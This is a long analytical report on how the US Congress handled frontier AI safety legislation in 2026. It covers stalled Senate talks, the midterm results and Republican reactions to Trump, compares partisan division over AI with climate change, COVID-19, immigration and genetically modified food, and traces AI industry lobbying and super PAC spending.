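Klobuchar's bill had seemed the most likely to advance. Majority Leader John Thune was working on it with her and said he had spoken to her about a "path forward" the evening Amodei published his essay. The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

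Each side had reasons to dislike that combination. Republicans who wanted little regulation would have had to let the federal government block models, while Cantwell opposed replacing state rules with a weak federal standard. Many Democrats and safety groups thought the talks might let the industry police itself.

It is hard to blame Trump for the stalled talks, because senators were already disagreeing before he posted about them. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. Trump's posts followed on 14 September and may have made a deal harder to reach. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would even introduce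 a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The parties also had little time to act. On 14 September, the House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Congress left for the election without passing a frontier AI law.

### The midterms and the fight over a new committee

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many of these voters were thinking about dangerous models and how many about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures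 to restrict data centres, which suggests that data centres accounted for much of the concern.

The election will change how Democrats talk about AI, partly by bringing new members into the party's ranks in Congress. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Representative-elect William Lawrence, also of Michigan, called for a pause in AI development. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, favours safety standards and independent checks. If Democrats sound more alarmed in 2027, new members may be one reason, even if no returning member has changed their mind.

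Democrats do not yet agree on who should lead their work on AI. Lieu and Bill Foster of Illinois had discussed a House select committee with Jeffries before the September warnings spread. Such a committee could consider together the security, jobs and energy questions that different committees now handle. Jeffries declined in October to rule it out, but after the election some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their authority. Lieu gained influence on 18 November, when House Democrats chose him as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

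Senators also disagreed about whether a new committee should handle AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both candidates for Democratic leader to support a select committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Van Hollen, one of the candidates, wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Cruz said it made no sense to take AI away from existing committees. On 1 December Democrats re-elected Schumer, who had not said whether he supported a new committee.

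### The session after the election

Obernolte hoped the House would pass his bill before the old Congress ended on 3 January 2027, while Republicans still controlled the chamber, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). His partnership with Lori Trahan was under strain. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from adding rules for AI developers on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

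This looks like an effect of the election. Trahan had accepted limits on state laws when she needed Republican votes to pass anything, but by November she could expect a Democratic majority within weeks. She still wanted audits and incident reports, so the dispute was again about who makes the rules. Lieu likewise accepted national rules but said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

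Members were still forming alliances across party lines. In November House members founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran and the Democrats Don Beyer and George Whitesides as co-chairs. It had more than two dozen members and planned to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. But Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat in line to chair the House science committee, expected AI to be harder to legislate on than quantum technology or fusion because it had become politicised, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

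Congress came closest to a recorded vote on AI in this period on 9 November, when the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that would also protect electricity customers from some data centre costs. That vote shows little about senators' views on frontier AI risk. In early December, Sanders called AI development a national emergency on the Senate floor, but members had still not agreed on what a safety law should contain or whether it should override state rules.

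### Whether Republicans followed Trump

Six Republicans left a clear enough record before and after 14 September to compare.

| Republican | Before Trump's posts | After Trump's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson | Said an emergency session would lose the race to China | Said companies could regulate themselves and a moratorium would lose the lead over China |
| John Thune | Discussed a catastrophic-risk bill with Klobuchar | Called the bill the "right approach" but was unsure it would gain support |
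| Ted Cruz | Called AI "scary stuff" and hoped to advance the same bill | Kept working on it, and in November hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk |
| Josh Hawley | Opened an investigation into OpenAI | Pressed for a vote on his testing bill with Blumenthal |
| Jay Obernolte | Introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan | Said "the sooner we can act, the better" |
| Nathaniel Moran | Introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu | Became co-chair of the AI safety caucus |

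These members showed little sign of moving towards the president. Only Johnson ended up close to Trump's position, and he had made similar comments the day before the posts. Thune became less confident about the bill's chances, but he didn't play down the danger. He had also said, as a direct alternative to Johnson's view, that Congress could set guardrails without harming America's position in the AI race.

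Hawley was perhaps the most skilful at disagreeing without starting a fight. His proposal went well beyond what Trump wanted, but he presented it as finishing the president's work. He praised the administration for testing some models informally and said he wanted "a little more process around it". In a letter to congressional leaders, however, he and Blumenthal wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

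These six are about 2% of the Republicans in Congress, and they were the least likely to change position. Most had already put their names to a bill or an investigation, so reversing themselves would have been embarrassing. Trump's posts probably mattered more to members who had not yet said anything. Downing, Knott and Norman expressed doubts in the days afterwards, but without earlier statements from them, nobody can tell whether they were following Trump or would have said the same anyway. A member who had planned to warn about AI and then decided to stay quiet would leave no evidence.

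Trump could also have influenced what Republicans did without changing what they believed. A bill he vetoes needs two-thirds of both chambers to become law, so even a senator alarmed by the warnings might decide to work on something else. Several senators who attended the Republican policy lunch on 15 September said the group did not discuss AI regulation in depth.

It is hard to draw a firm conclusion, mainly because there is no comparison group of similar Republicans who heard Coxon and Amodei but not Trump. Democrats heard the same warnings and faced the same election, but they also had a reason to react against the president. A wider gap between the parties could therefore come from Democrats moving away from him just as easily as from Republicans moving towards him. Tillis did not face the next election, but he is only one case.

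Voters were turning against data centres, which gave Republicans in close races a reason to sound tougher on AI companies just as Trump was giving them a reason to sound calmer. The two pressures may have cancelled out, in which case these members' positions would appear unchanged even though both pressures had influenced them.

#### The dispute over chips

In November, Republicans opposed the administration over sales of advanced AI chips to China. The administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Reports then emerged about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied it. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee,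 released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped as of May.

Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Jeffries appealed to "traditional Republicans" to help, according to *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back* (Parks, 2026). Johnson's support for limits on an American company suggests that his talk of a race with China was more than loyalty to Trump or a convenient argument against regulation. But his party had just lost its majority, so he may also have found the president easier to oppose than in September.

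Democrats supported the same restrictions but drew a broader lesson from the scandal. After Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to regulate technology companies.

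## How AI compares with climate, COVID-19, immigration and genetically modified food

Members of Congress have argued about frontier AI for only a few years, so it is hard to tell whether a party divide will last. Other issues have longer records. Democrats and Republicans diverged on climate change over about two decades and on immigration over about four, but on COVID-19 within weeks. Hearings on genetically modified food showed less sign of a divide.

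### Who spoke about climate change

Climate change is a good test of issue ownership theory because American political scientists usually count the environment among the issues on which voters trust Democrats more. If the theory is right, Democrats should have talked about climate change more than Republicans did.

For *'Time to Wake Up'*, Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020) collected House and Senate floor speeches from 1996 to 2015 that contained "climate change", "global warming" or "greenhouse gas". They excluded text that members had submitted without speaking it, which left 5,707 speeches. They then kept only the 2,727 that used the terms at least twice, because many speeches mentioned the climate only in passing. Including speeches with a single mention would have more than doubled the total. Counting AI speeches would require the same choice, since members often mention AI in a list of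 other things.

Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, gave 139 of the speeches, more than anyone else. That is 5% of the whole collection and 12% of the speeches Democratic senators gave after he took office in 2007. In April 2012 he began to speak on climate change every week the Senate met, beside a poster that read "Time to Wake Up", and from then on he gave 32% of the Democratic senators' speeches.

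Based on the 12% figure, Democratic senators gave about 1,160 climate speeches between 2007 and 2015. That is more than 40% of the collection, which also covers Republicans, the House and the 11 years before 2007. Democrats therefore probably spoke more than Republicans overall, as ownership theory predicts. However, one senator gave nearly a third of the Democratic senators' climate speeches after April 2012.

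The theory does worse on the most important debate, in June 2008, when the Senate considered a cap-and-trade bill that would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. That was the busiest week of the 20 years. Republicans said a lot about the bill, but Democrats, who controlled the Senate, stayed largely silent because petrol cost nearly $4 a gallon and they didn't want to raise their constituents' energy bills. A similar bill passed the House in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Democrats who warn about superintelligence when doing so carries no political risk could go just as quiet once a bill threatens to make their own voters worse off.

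Guber and colleagues also cite research showing that members are more likely to speak when their party is in the minority. Whitehouse doesn't fit that pattern, because Democrats held the Senate and the presidency when he began his weekly speeches. He was reacting to his own side's silence after the bill failed. He later complained that even the Obama White House had avoided mentioning climate change in those years.

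### What each party said about it

The researchers used topic modelling to sort the speeches into 18 subjects. Republicans gave more attention to cap-and-trade, international agreements, energy production and doubts about the science, while Democrats focused more on extreme weather, public health and the jobs that clean energy might create. The parties' differences on the most divisive topics were within the margin of error in 1996 but grew over the following years.

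Melting ice and rising temperatures were a partial exception, because a few Republicans joined Democrats in giving speeches on them. The most prominent were Wayne Gilchrest and Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland, a state exposed to rising seas. A harm that threatens one place can give its representatives a reason to break with their party. Marsha Blackburn's defence of Tennessee's musicians against AI imitation is similar, but loss of control over AI would not threaten one state more than another.

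Topic models group text by vocabulary, so they don't identify which side a speaker is on. A Democrat who attacked climate denial used much the same words as the deniers, and the model assigned parts of their speeches to the same topic. It would likewise group a senator who called AI extinction a hoax with one who complained about the word "hoax".

Some Republicans also changed how they expressed their doubts about climate science. Early attacks were direct, but after 2009 more members told stories. In 2010 John Carter of Texas described a round of golf in his youth during which the temperature fell from about 90 degrees to 20, and asked whether that was the Bush administration's fault. Guber and colleagues argue that such stories are more persuasive than the Democrats' facts and harder to rebut, but they base this on earlier persuasion research and did not test the speeches on listeners.

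James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, told the Senate that global warming was a hoax and that "even if it is not, we couldn't do it". A politician can give up the first objection and keep the second. On AI, Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, while Mike Johnson relied more on the claim that a pause would hand the lead to China. If further incidents make it hard to call the danger a hoax, the argument about China could still be enough to stop a bill.

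### Whether Democratic warnings put Republican voters off

Voters divided by party on climate change too. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about it grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to Gallup figures cited by the Breakthrough Institute.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic politicians helped to cause the partisan divide over climate change by talking about it. They say Republican voters heard in the news that Democrats cared about climate change, and became more sceptical of the science in response. The researchers combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014 and each quarter from 2001, and compared it with an automated analysis of news coverage. Messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, tended to go together with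 changes in scepticism, including among Republicans.

Two trends can move together without one causing the other, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party messages. Its 3,000 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, whose workers may respond to politics differently from other voters. But the experiment and the polls have different weaknesses, so together they make a stronger case than either would alone.

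Conservatives' doubts about climate change seem to come partly from what politicians said about it, not just from a general distrust of science. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news had no effect on their doubts about evolution. A general distrust of science should have produced similar patterns on both.

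These findings lead to opposite advice for a party that wants action. Guber and colleagues think Whitehouse's speeches show that far more are needed, because they keep the subject in the news and challenge misinformation. If Merkley and Stecula are right, more speeches by Democrats could also harden Republican opposition. The speaker's party may matter more than the number of speeches, because a warning from a Republican gives Republican voters no reason to react against the other party.

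The question will become pressing for AI in January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees and their warnings will probably get more news coverage. In October 2026, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who rated the risk of human extinction from AI as high differed by 16 points, about the size of the climate gap in 2000. The poll questions differ too much to show that AI is following the same path as climate. But if Republican voters became less worried in 2027 while Republican politicians kept saying the same things, that would be a warning sign.

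Republican members may also misjudge what their voters think. Guber and colleagues cite research that found Republican members and their staff had "wildly inaccurate" views of their constituents' preferences on climate policy. Most Republican voters favour government review of advanced AI models, but if members are equally mistaken about AI, that support may have little influence on them.

### COVID-19 and the speed of division

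A new danger can divide Congress almost at once. In *Elusive consensus*, Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) studied tweets by members of the House and Senate in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They measured polarisation by how well a model could identify a member's party from a tweet, much like the partisanship measure for floor speeches. At first the model could hardly distinguish the parties. Polarisation then rose quickly and peaked in the week beginning 9 February 2020, according to Ohio State University's *Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19*. It dipped in early to mid March and rose again late in the month, as members debated economic relief.

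According to *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*, Democrats were more likely to write about threats to public health, personal safety and American workers, and Republicans about China, businesses, blame and reopening the economy. A model identified the writer's party correctly 76% of the time.

Chamber of Progress reported a similar contrast in the 2023 AI hearings, where Republicans talked more about China and Democrats more about labour. COVID-19 and AI have little in common, so the most likely explanation is that members of each party connected a new subject to concerns they already had. Such frames take no time to develop because members have used them before.

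The February peak came weeks before states closed schools and businesses, so the cost of those closures can't explain it. Costs better explain the rise in late March, when the parties were deciding who should receive money.

Tweets probably make members look more divided than hearings do. On Twitter, members choose the subject, no witness answers them, and their followers reward attacks. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), which covers messages from 2009 to 2022, reports that congressional rhetoric became more partisan and negative as members used social media more. Partisan and negative messages got more positive engagement online than other messages did, and more than they got offline. *Meaningful messaging* (Box-Steffensmeier and Moses, 2021) also found clear party differences in the tone of members' posts about COVID-19, and that tone affected how far a post spread. A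 study of how members talk about AI would therefore probably find a wider partisan gap in their tweets than in their questions to witnesses.

#### Praise for the vaccine

Republicans were positive about some parts of the pandemic response. *Partisan Differences in Legislators’ Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* covers 14,519 tweets about vaccines that 1,463 state and 521 federal legislators posted between February and December 2020. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use terms such as "innovation" and "record time" and to praise Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's programme to develop a vaccine.

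Prominent Republicans played down COVID-19 while their colleagues praised the technology that would defeat it. Both messages suited a party that held the presidency, because they made the problem look smaller and the president's response look better. Chueri and Törnberg similarly found that governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity in speeches about AI and work. This is a reason to expect some Republicans to speak more warmly of AI under Trump, even if they have no settled view of it.

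#### Canada's different response

COVID-19 did not divide Canadian politicians in the same way. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* describes tweets by members of parliament from three national parties between 1 January and 28 March 2020. The researchers read all 1,260 tweets in their sample that mentioned COVID-19. Members of each party stressed social distancing and hygiene about equally often, and none wrote that people were exaggerating the danger.

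Leadership is one plausible reason for the contrast. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* notes that Trump and other prominent Republicans consistently played down the seriousness of COVID-19. The Canadian sample contains nothing comparable. But the countries also have different party systems, and the Canadian data end before the longest arguments over restrictions began. The comparison shows that a national emergency does not have to split a legislature within weeks, but not that the United States would have stayed united under another president.

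### Immigration and the limits of a president's influence

The record on immigration is long enough to show what happened before a president took a side. In *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined more than 17 million congressional speeches from 1880 to 2020. They used a sample labelled by people to train software, which found about 200,000 speeches on immigration and classified each as favourable, hostile or neutral. They measured each year's tone as the percentage of favourable speeches minus the percentage of hostile ones.

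Congress was hostile to immigration on average until the Second World War and has been favourable in nearly every session since the early 1950s. The parties began to separate in the late 1970s, under Jimmy Carter, and the gap widened steadily. By 2020 Democrats were more favourable than they had ever been, while Republicans were about as hostile as the average member had been in the 1920s. The average for Congress as a whole hides this split, and Congress could likewise become more worried about AI overall while one party became less so.

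Carter and Ronald Reagan both spoke more favourably about immigration than the average member of Congress, so neither explains why Republicans turned against it. Trump was the first modern president to sound more hostile to immigration than the average member of his own party, but he took office almost 40 years after the gap between the parties opened. A president can widen or speed up a divide, as Trump may have done on COVID-19, but the parties divided on immigration without a president's help.

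The immigration gap also appeared more than a decade before the parties' language diverged overall. In Senate speeches on all subjects, Hofmarcher and colleagues first find a considerable gap between the typical Republican and the typical Democrat in the 1991–1993 Congress. Starting with the 1997–1999 Congress, the middle halves of the two parties no longer overlapped. Climate speeches diverged during and after those years, so part of that split may reflect the wider trend. AI has no earlier, less divided period for comparison, because the parties already spoke differently about almost everything when ChatGPT appeared.

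Card and colleagues also compared the parties' use of 14 frames for immigration, using a list of words for each frame. A century ago the two parties used nearly the same frames. In the past two decades, Republicans have more often described immigration in terms of crime, legality and threats, and Democrats in terms of families, victims and contributions. The parties used economic terms equally often.

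In speeches about immigration, the parties mentioned Mexico at almost the same rate but differed in tone. Members of both parties also bring up China when they discuss AI, and counting those mentions would miss any difference in tone. Speeches that mentioned Mexican immigrants were more hostile than those that mentioned Italian immigrants, and the gap was about as large as the one between Republicans and Democrats. A researcher comparing the parties on AI would therefore need to check that they were talking about the same kind of AI.

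### Witnesses on abortion and genetically modified food

The majority party chooses most of the witnesses at AI hearings, but speeches and tweets can't show whether a party invites witnesses who agree with it. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 hearings on abortion (7,363 statements) and 14 on genetically modified food (2,810 statements) from 2005 to 2023.

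One language model picked out arguments, defined as claims with at least one supporting reason. Another scored how similar each member's arguments were to the witnesses', from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The researchers then compared members' scores when their party held the majority with their scores when it did not. If parties invite people who share their views, members' arguments should be more similar to the witnesses' when their own party does the inviting.

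Republicans did so in the abortion hearings, where the difference was statistically significant for them but not for Democrats. The pattern did not appear in the hearings on genetically modified food. Democratic members devoted the largest share of their statements to argument in the abortion hearings, while witnesses did in the hearings on genetically modified food. Irani and colleagues conclude that members use hearings on heated issues to present their own case and hearings on technical issues to learn from experts.

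That conclusion is plausible, but the method has weaknesses. Fourteen hearings may be too few to detect a modest pattern. Members and witnesses can also use nearly the same words while disagreeing, as when one says a procedure is safe and the other says it is unsafe. And a member might sound like a witness because the testimony was convincing. The two sets of hearings did not differ significantly on the researchers' overall measures of the amount and variety of argument.

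So far, the prominent hearings on AI risk look more like the ones on genetically modified food. In 2023 John Kennedy asked the witnesses to tell him what rules to write, and in 2025 members of both parties asked Mark Beall and Jack Clark to explain what advanced systems might do. Ted Budd's hearing on the benefits of AI, with its three industry witnesses, fits better with the idea that chairs invite people who agree with them. Researchers could use the change of majority in January 2027 to repeat the comparison on AI. If Democrats start to sound much more like the witnesses and Republicans much less, hearings on AI will have begun to resemble those on abortion.

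### Conditions that went with division

None of these researchers set out to explain why some issues divide Congress and others don't, and a handful of issues is too few to settle the question. A few circumstances recur in the cases where the parties split, though each has an exception.

| Condition | Example of division | Exception or limit | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president takes a side | Trump played down COVID-19 | On immigration the parties split long before Trump | Trump called the danger a hoax, then signed a voluntary safety accord |
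| Costs fall on one party's supporters | Republicans defended oil, coal and gas | Democrats also feared higher energy bills in 2008 | Most voters in both parties oppose data centres near them |
| The issue joins an older dispute | Climate policy became an argument about taxes and regulation | Genetically modified food stayed more technical in hearings | AI joins disputes over regulation and China, but state powers divide Republicans |
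| Advocates belong mostly to one party | Whitehouse and other Democrats led on climate | Two Maryland Republicans spoke about rising seas | Sanders and many Democrats, but also Hawley, Kennedy and company heads |

A link to an older dispute is the best-supported explanation for partisan division. Climate change, COVID-19 and immigration all have such a link, and abortion was itself an old dispute. A president's statements seem neither necessary, as immigration shows, nor sufficient, since most Republicans who had already taken a position on AI kept it after Trump's posts. The evidence for costs as an explanation is the weakest. Costs silenced Democrats on cap-and-trade more than they divided the parties, and both parties used economic language equally on immigration.

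AI partly meets all four conditions, so a partisan split would not be surprising. But Republicans disagree with each other about preemption, and as long as that dispute dominates the bills, they will struggle to take a single position on AI.

### Where the comparison fails

Guber and colleagues summarise research documenting how corporate lobbyists, conservative think tanks and partisan news outlets worked to cast doubt on climate science. On AI, by contrast, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned about their own products and agreed that development should slow down. A Republican who doubts the danger therefore has to disagree with the industry, which is awkward for a party that often defends business.

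Some Republicans have responded to AI companies' warnings by questioning the companies' motives, as Troy Downing and Brad Knott did in September. Critics can more easily dismiss a warning as self-serving when it comes from a company, though it is harder for them to call it hostile to business. Democrats who distrust large technology firms can be just as suspicious, so the two parties share a doubt about these companies that they never shared about climate scientists.

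Experts also agree less about extreme AI risks than about the cause of climate change. When most of the climate speeches were given, scientists overwhelmingly agreed that human activity was warming the planet, and a member who denied it was rejecting a large body of measurements. AI researchers disagree about how likely loss of control or extinction is. A member who doubts those outcomes may be siding with one group of experts against another, so labelling every such speech "denial" would be misleading. The label fits better when a member plays down AI-enabled cyberattacks, because those have already happened.

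Republicans such as Hawley, Kennedy, Jay Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran have put their names to bills on dangerous AI, which is the most encouraging difference for people who want a law. But climate policy once had support from both parties too. The cap-and-trade bill of 2008 carried the name of John Warner, a Virginia Republican, and conservatives had earlier liked emissions trading because it relied on markets. Republicans later called cap-and-trade "cap-and-tax" and campaigned against it. The parties' division over AI is closer to their division over climate change in 2008 than in 2015, when they were much further apart.

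## How industry and safety groups influence the debate

AI companies, investors and safety groups all try to influence how Congress deals with AI, and they often oppose one another. They send witnesses to hearings, brief members, hire lobbyists, pay for election advertisements and publish letters. A meeting or a donation proves only that a group has access to a member. A member who then uses the group's phrases may have learned them from the group, but the group may also have picked them up from the member, or both may have read them in the news. To prove influence, one would have to show that the group caused the member to change position.

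### Witnesses, briefings and fellowships

Industry witnesses were the largest group at the Senate Judiciary hearings that Leach studied and at Ted Budd's Commerce hearing, but only one of the three witnesses at the June 2025 hearing on China came from industry. Mark Beall testified at the China hearing for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that wants the government to prepare for AGI.

Beall's testimony shows how hard it is to trace an idea. When Nathaniel Moran asked him which line China must not cross, Beall named the automation of AI research. Eleven months later, 35 House members asked the government to watch for sudden jumps in how well models help build their successors. They may have got this concern from Beall, but Moran had brought up AI research by AI systems himself. Witnesses submit written testimony before a hearing, though, so Moran may have got the idea from Beall's.

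Influence is easier to trace when members of Congress name their sources. Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton on losing control of AI, and a bipartisan letter from 35 House members cited Anthropic's report on its own Mythos model.

Lori Trahan's case comes closest to proven influence, because she said Mythos motivated her to support Jay Obernolte's draft limits on state AI laws. But Anthropic backs tougher state laws such as those in New York and California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Its announcement about Mythos may therefore have led her to support a bill the company would not have chosen.

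Staff fellowships leave even less evidence of their influence. A fellowship pays an expert to work in a congressional office, where the fellow may comment on bills or draft questions that the member then asks in public. Nobody seems to have counted the fellows who worked on AI in 2025 and 2026, or traced a member's phrase about frontier AI back to one of them.

### Lobbying and OpenAI's change of position

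OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on direct lobbying, according to Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, which credits the figure to Issue One, a political reform group. The figure is second-hand and has no clear dates, so it is only a rough guide. Companies such as Alphabet and Meta also lobby on taxes, privacy and competition law, so much of the money may have been spent on issues unrelated to frontier AI.

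Lobbyists mostly talk to members and staff in private, and there seems to be no published example of a lobbyist's draft on frontier AI reappearing in a member's statement or bill.

Companies' public positions are easier to compare with what members of Congress say. In June 2026 the Los Angeles Times described OpenAI as wanting only the federal government to regulate AI. On 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon quit the industry, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

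Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill for mandatory testing a year before OpenAI's announcement, so they can't have got the idea from it. If anything, the company moved towards their position. OpenAI could still influence the details, because a call for mandatory national rules doesn't settle how strict the rules should be or whether they should replace state laws. Senators were arguing about both points that week.

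### Two networks that court both parties

Most of the AI industry's election money in 2026 went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First followed within months to oppose it. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, as Stan (2026) describes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

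The table combines two pages, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Networks*, from a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The figures for Leading the Future cover the whole election, while those for Public First stop on 9 July 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
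| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $4.7 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $98,000 |

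Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, holds a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the networks, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That condition may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a group's research and policy work, the group can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

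Voters can't see all the sources of either side's money. Neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, has to name its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The industry was divided, and other companies ran their own campaigns. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Meta set up a super PAC partly to resist state AI rules, and that more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races by August. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026), White said the fight between the two main networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

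### Which races the networks chose

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a higher combined total for the two main networks alone, with Public First reporting that it spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spending at least $54 million. That total probably includes spending the tracker leaves out, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

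Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, put more than $445 million into the election, so any total for "AI money" depends on whether it includes him.

The most expensive election fight over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. The industry network Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, the only candidate it spent against, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

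The Bores race makes Public First's spending look far more Democratic than it otherwise would. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent by the two networks for or against Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $13 million from Public First. Excluding that race, Public First had spent about $2.5 million supporting Democrats by 9 July, about half of what it spent supporting Republicans.

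Leading the Future's largest expenditure in the general election was $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent more than $1 million each on Republican Julia Letlow's Senate campaign in Louisiana and the House campaigns of several Democrats, including Jesse Jackson in Illinois and Ritchie Torres in New York.

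Public First backed Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, among others. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that one of its committees spent more than $1.6 million in her primary. It also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants tighter AI rules, spent heavily against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, who both lost.

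Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, so its high success rate mainly reflects its support for candidates who were likely to win anyway. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

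### Whether the money changed what candidates said

Many of the advertisements never mentioned AI, so they weren't meant to change how voters thought about it. The Texas Tribune (2026) found this in Texas, where at least seven congressional candidates received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked groups. Elsewhere, one AI-funded advertisement quoted Donald Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies.

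An advertisement like that can make a future member grateful or wary, but it can't persuade voters that AI is a race with China or a danger to humanity. If the money affected speeches in Congress, it probably did so through private access or fear of the next election.

The closest match in wording comes from Chris Gober of Texas, a candidate who was not a member of Congress. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm that praised him for "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China. Gober told CNN that he wanted policies "that ensure America wins the global technology race". He had worked with Musk and Ted Cruz, so he could have held this view before the group chose him.

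Some members already had a record on AI before the Leading the Future network spent money to support them. Torres described AI as a race at the June 2025 hearing on China, two months before the network existed, and it later spent $1.1 million supporting him. It also backed Obernolte, who had already led the House task force on AI, as one of its "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

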